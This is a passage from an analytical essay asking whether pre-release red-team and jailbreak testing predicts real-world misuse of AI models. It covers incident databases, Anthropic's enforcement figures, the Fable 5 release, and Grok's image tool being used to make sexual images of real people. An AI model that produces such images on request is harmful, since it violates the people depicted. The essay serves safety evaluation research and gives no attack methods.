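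Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI use would help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, plots such a ratio for frontier AI. It also reports that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, which means it more than quadrupled. If incidents had doubled that year, incidents per dollar spent would have fallen by more than half. But business spending is a poor measure of how much fraudsters use AI, so a developer would need a separate measure of use for each kind of harm.

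New laws don't yet fill these gaps. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU requires some AI companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but the authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few large developers and the most serious events, and it also has no requirement to publish.

### What enforcement counts measure

Developers can count misuse that never reaches the news, but their published totals depend heavily on how they look for it. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. Its half-yearly total then fell by more than a third and, within another year, rose more than sixteenfold. These swings probably reflect changes in enforcement as well as misuse. The rise in risk scores among the attackers Anthropic banned could also reflect changes in enforcement, misuse, or both.

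Reports about child abuse material show one such change. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic sent 613 pieces of content to the American clearing house for these reports. The only detection method it described at the time was software that recognises copies of known images. A year later, it sent 15,079 reports, 2,018 of which came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown material. The classifier explains only a small part of the increase, since 12,614 reports came from matches with known images. More users, wider checking and the switch from counting pieces of content to counting reports may explain some of the rest. These figures mainly concern files that people upload, so they are weak evidence of whether Claude resists requests to produce harmful material.

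| Source | What it counts | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Events that software identifies in the news | Unreported harm; one event may become several entries, or many events one |
| AI Incident Database | Events that volunteers submit and editors accept | Harm that few contributors notice; entries range from one person to thousands |
| Account bans | Accounts that a developer closes for any listed reason | Undetected misuse; one attacker may have many accounts, and many bans involve no victim |
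| Child abuse reports | Material that a developer detects and reports | Undetected material; totals change with detection methods and units |

A developer that improves its detection will ban more accounts, so its model may look less safe. If the same developer also has a thorough red team, a reader making a simple comparison could even conclude that thorough testing causes misuse.

### The missing Fable and Mythos cases

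Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described only one misuse case involving Fable or Mythos models, a case of distillation. The other cases, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The test result may have predicted this difference. Strong safeguards could explain it, but so could several other things.

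| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Anthropic says they greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful computer tasks | Blocked and successful attempts per million requests, compared with Opus |
| Access | Organisations had to qualify for Mythos | Misuse rates among approved and ordinary customers |
| Price | Subscribers had to buy credits for Fable after a short introductory period | Whether attackers with stolen keys, who pay nothing, chose Fable |
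| Release date | The public could use Fable for only part of the period | A later report covering a full period of availability |
| Detection | Investigations take time, and Opus answered some requests sent to Fable | Random checks of Fable accounts and redirected requests |

The release date alone could explain much of the result. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model came out on 9 June and went offline within three days. Anthropic restored it on 1 July. If the reporting period ran from 1 December to 31 August, Fable was available for about 65 of 274 days. If it handled a fifth of all Claude use on those days, it would account for about 5% of use over the whole period.

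Anthropic's report describes 30 cases of influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons and biological misuse, none of which involved Fable. If Fable had 5% of all use, an invented figure, and attackers chose models in the same proportions as other customers, the chance that none of 30 independent cases would involve it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Including the computer attacks would lower this figure, but many operations had begun before June, which makes Fable's absence less surprising. Anthropic did not choose its cases at random, but the calculation shows that Fable could easily be absent even if its safeguards were no better than those of other models.

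Price is a less convincing explanation for some attackers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July and then needed usage credits. That might put off a small-time fraudster who could write the same messages with a cheaper model, but the intruders who used stolen keys had no such reason to economise.

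Redirected requests also make the record harder to interpret. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, took over Fable's sensitive requests at launch. If Anthropic classified conversations by the model that answered, somebody who tried to misuse Fable could appear in the report as an Opus user. Fable's safeguards would still have succeeded, but a lack of recorded Fable misuse would not mean that nobody had tried.

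The distillation case is an exception. A company that wants to train its own model on Claude's answers has good reason to seek the strongest version, while a propagandist can manage with a weaker one. The lack of other cases may therefore partly reflect how few attackers needed Fable. To separate the effect of low demand from that of safeguards, Anthropic would have to publish how many people tried to misuse each model, as well as how many succeeded.

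### Grok and the question of prior testing

Grok's image tool raises the opposite problem. In early 2026, untrained users easily made sexual images of real people with it. If an ordinary request was enough, these incidents belong to *B* in the equation, and a low success rate for jailbreaks would not have predicted them. Almost every successful request could also cause harm, because the image itself violates the person it shows.

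The pattern was known years earlier. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, where secondary-school students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nudes and shared them in group chats. A red team preparing for the launch of an image editor could have copied that behaviour using photographs of consenting adults. Laws against making images of child abuse would have restricted some tests, but they would not have restricted this one, because its subjects would have been adults.

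The Grok episode's implications for prediction depend on what its developer, xAI, had tested beforehand. If no tester had tried to use the tool to undress people in photographs, the tests had a gap in coverage, and the episode is not evidence about whether a relevant test would have worked. If testers had tried it, succeeded easily and reported the problem, the red team predicted the misuse and the failure was the decision to release the tool. If the tool had refused in testing and complied after release, the test did not match the live product closely enough. A dated record of xAI's tests, results and later changes to the tool would distinguish these possibilities.

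The outcome would be hard to count even with that record. A database could list the whole episode as one incident, although each person pictured is a separate victim. Victims need not have used Grok, so a survey of its users would miss many of them. The number of people depicted per million edited images would measure this kind of misuse better than the number of news stories.

### A study that would settle the question

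A convincing study would record its predictions before release and later check them against incident rates. It would need several developers and many releases, because researchers can't tell from one model whether better test results go with less misuse. Eight releases and seven harm areas, for example, would provide 56 comparisons, though results for the same model would not be fully independent.

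The first step is to define each outcome precisely. Mengesha and colleagues suggest questions of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the group at risk, O is what exposes it to harm, R is the harmful event and T is the period. For rental fraud, the question might be "Among conversations that include requests for help with property adverts, how many contribute to the theft of a deposit per quarter?"

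Red teams would then test the version the developer intends to release, with all its safeguards on. For each harm area, forecasters would make one prediction using expected use and the previous model's incident rate, and another that also used the red-team results. An outside body would hold both sets of predictions until the outcomes were known. If the second set were no more accurate, the red-team results would not have improved the forecasts, though they could still have been useful for finding flaws.

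After release, researchers would have to estimate how many incidents they had missed. One way is to compare two separate sources. Suppose a developer's investigators find 80 frauds involving its model, banks and police find 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The investigators found 40% of the cases that banks and police found. If the sources are independent, the investigators also found about 40% of all the frauds, so the total is about 200. If both sources tend to notice the same careless criminals, the real total is higher.

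The next table applies this adjustment to two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 80 | 60 |
| Estimated share found | 40% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents | 200 | 600 |
| Relevant conversations | 10 million | 20 million |
| Estimated incidents per million conversations | 20 | 30 |

Model A has more known incidents but the lower estimated incident rate. Researchers who compared raw counts would therefore conclude that the wrong red-team result had predicted incidents accurately.

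If testers find a serious weakness and the developer fixes it, few incidents may follow, and the original result will look like a bad forecast. The study should therefore base its predictions on a final test after the fixes. Developers would also have to record every later change to the model or its safeguards, and the forecast would apply only until the next major change. New versions arrive every few months, so some harm areas might have too few incidents in that time for a useful comparison.

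The study would work best for fraud, malware and fake sexual images, which are common enough to count. Every model would probably have zero biological attacks, whatever its red team had found. For those attacks, researchers could instead measure an earlier outcome, such as how often unauthorised users obtained dangerous help, but they would have to estimate separately how often that help leads to an attack.
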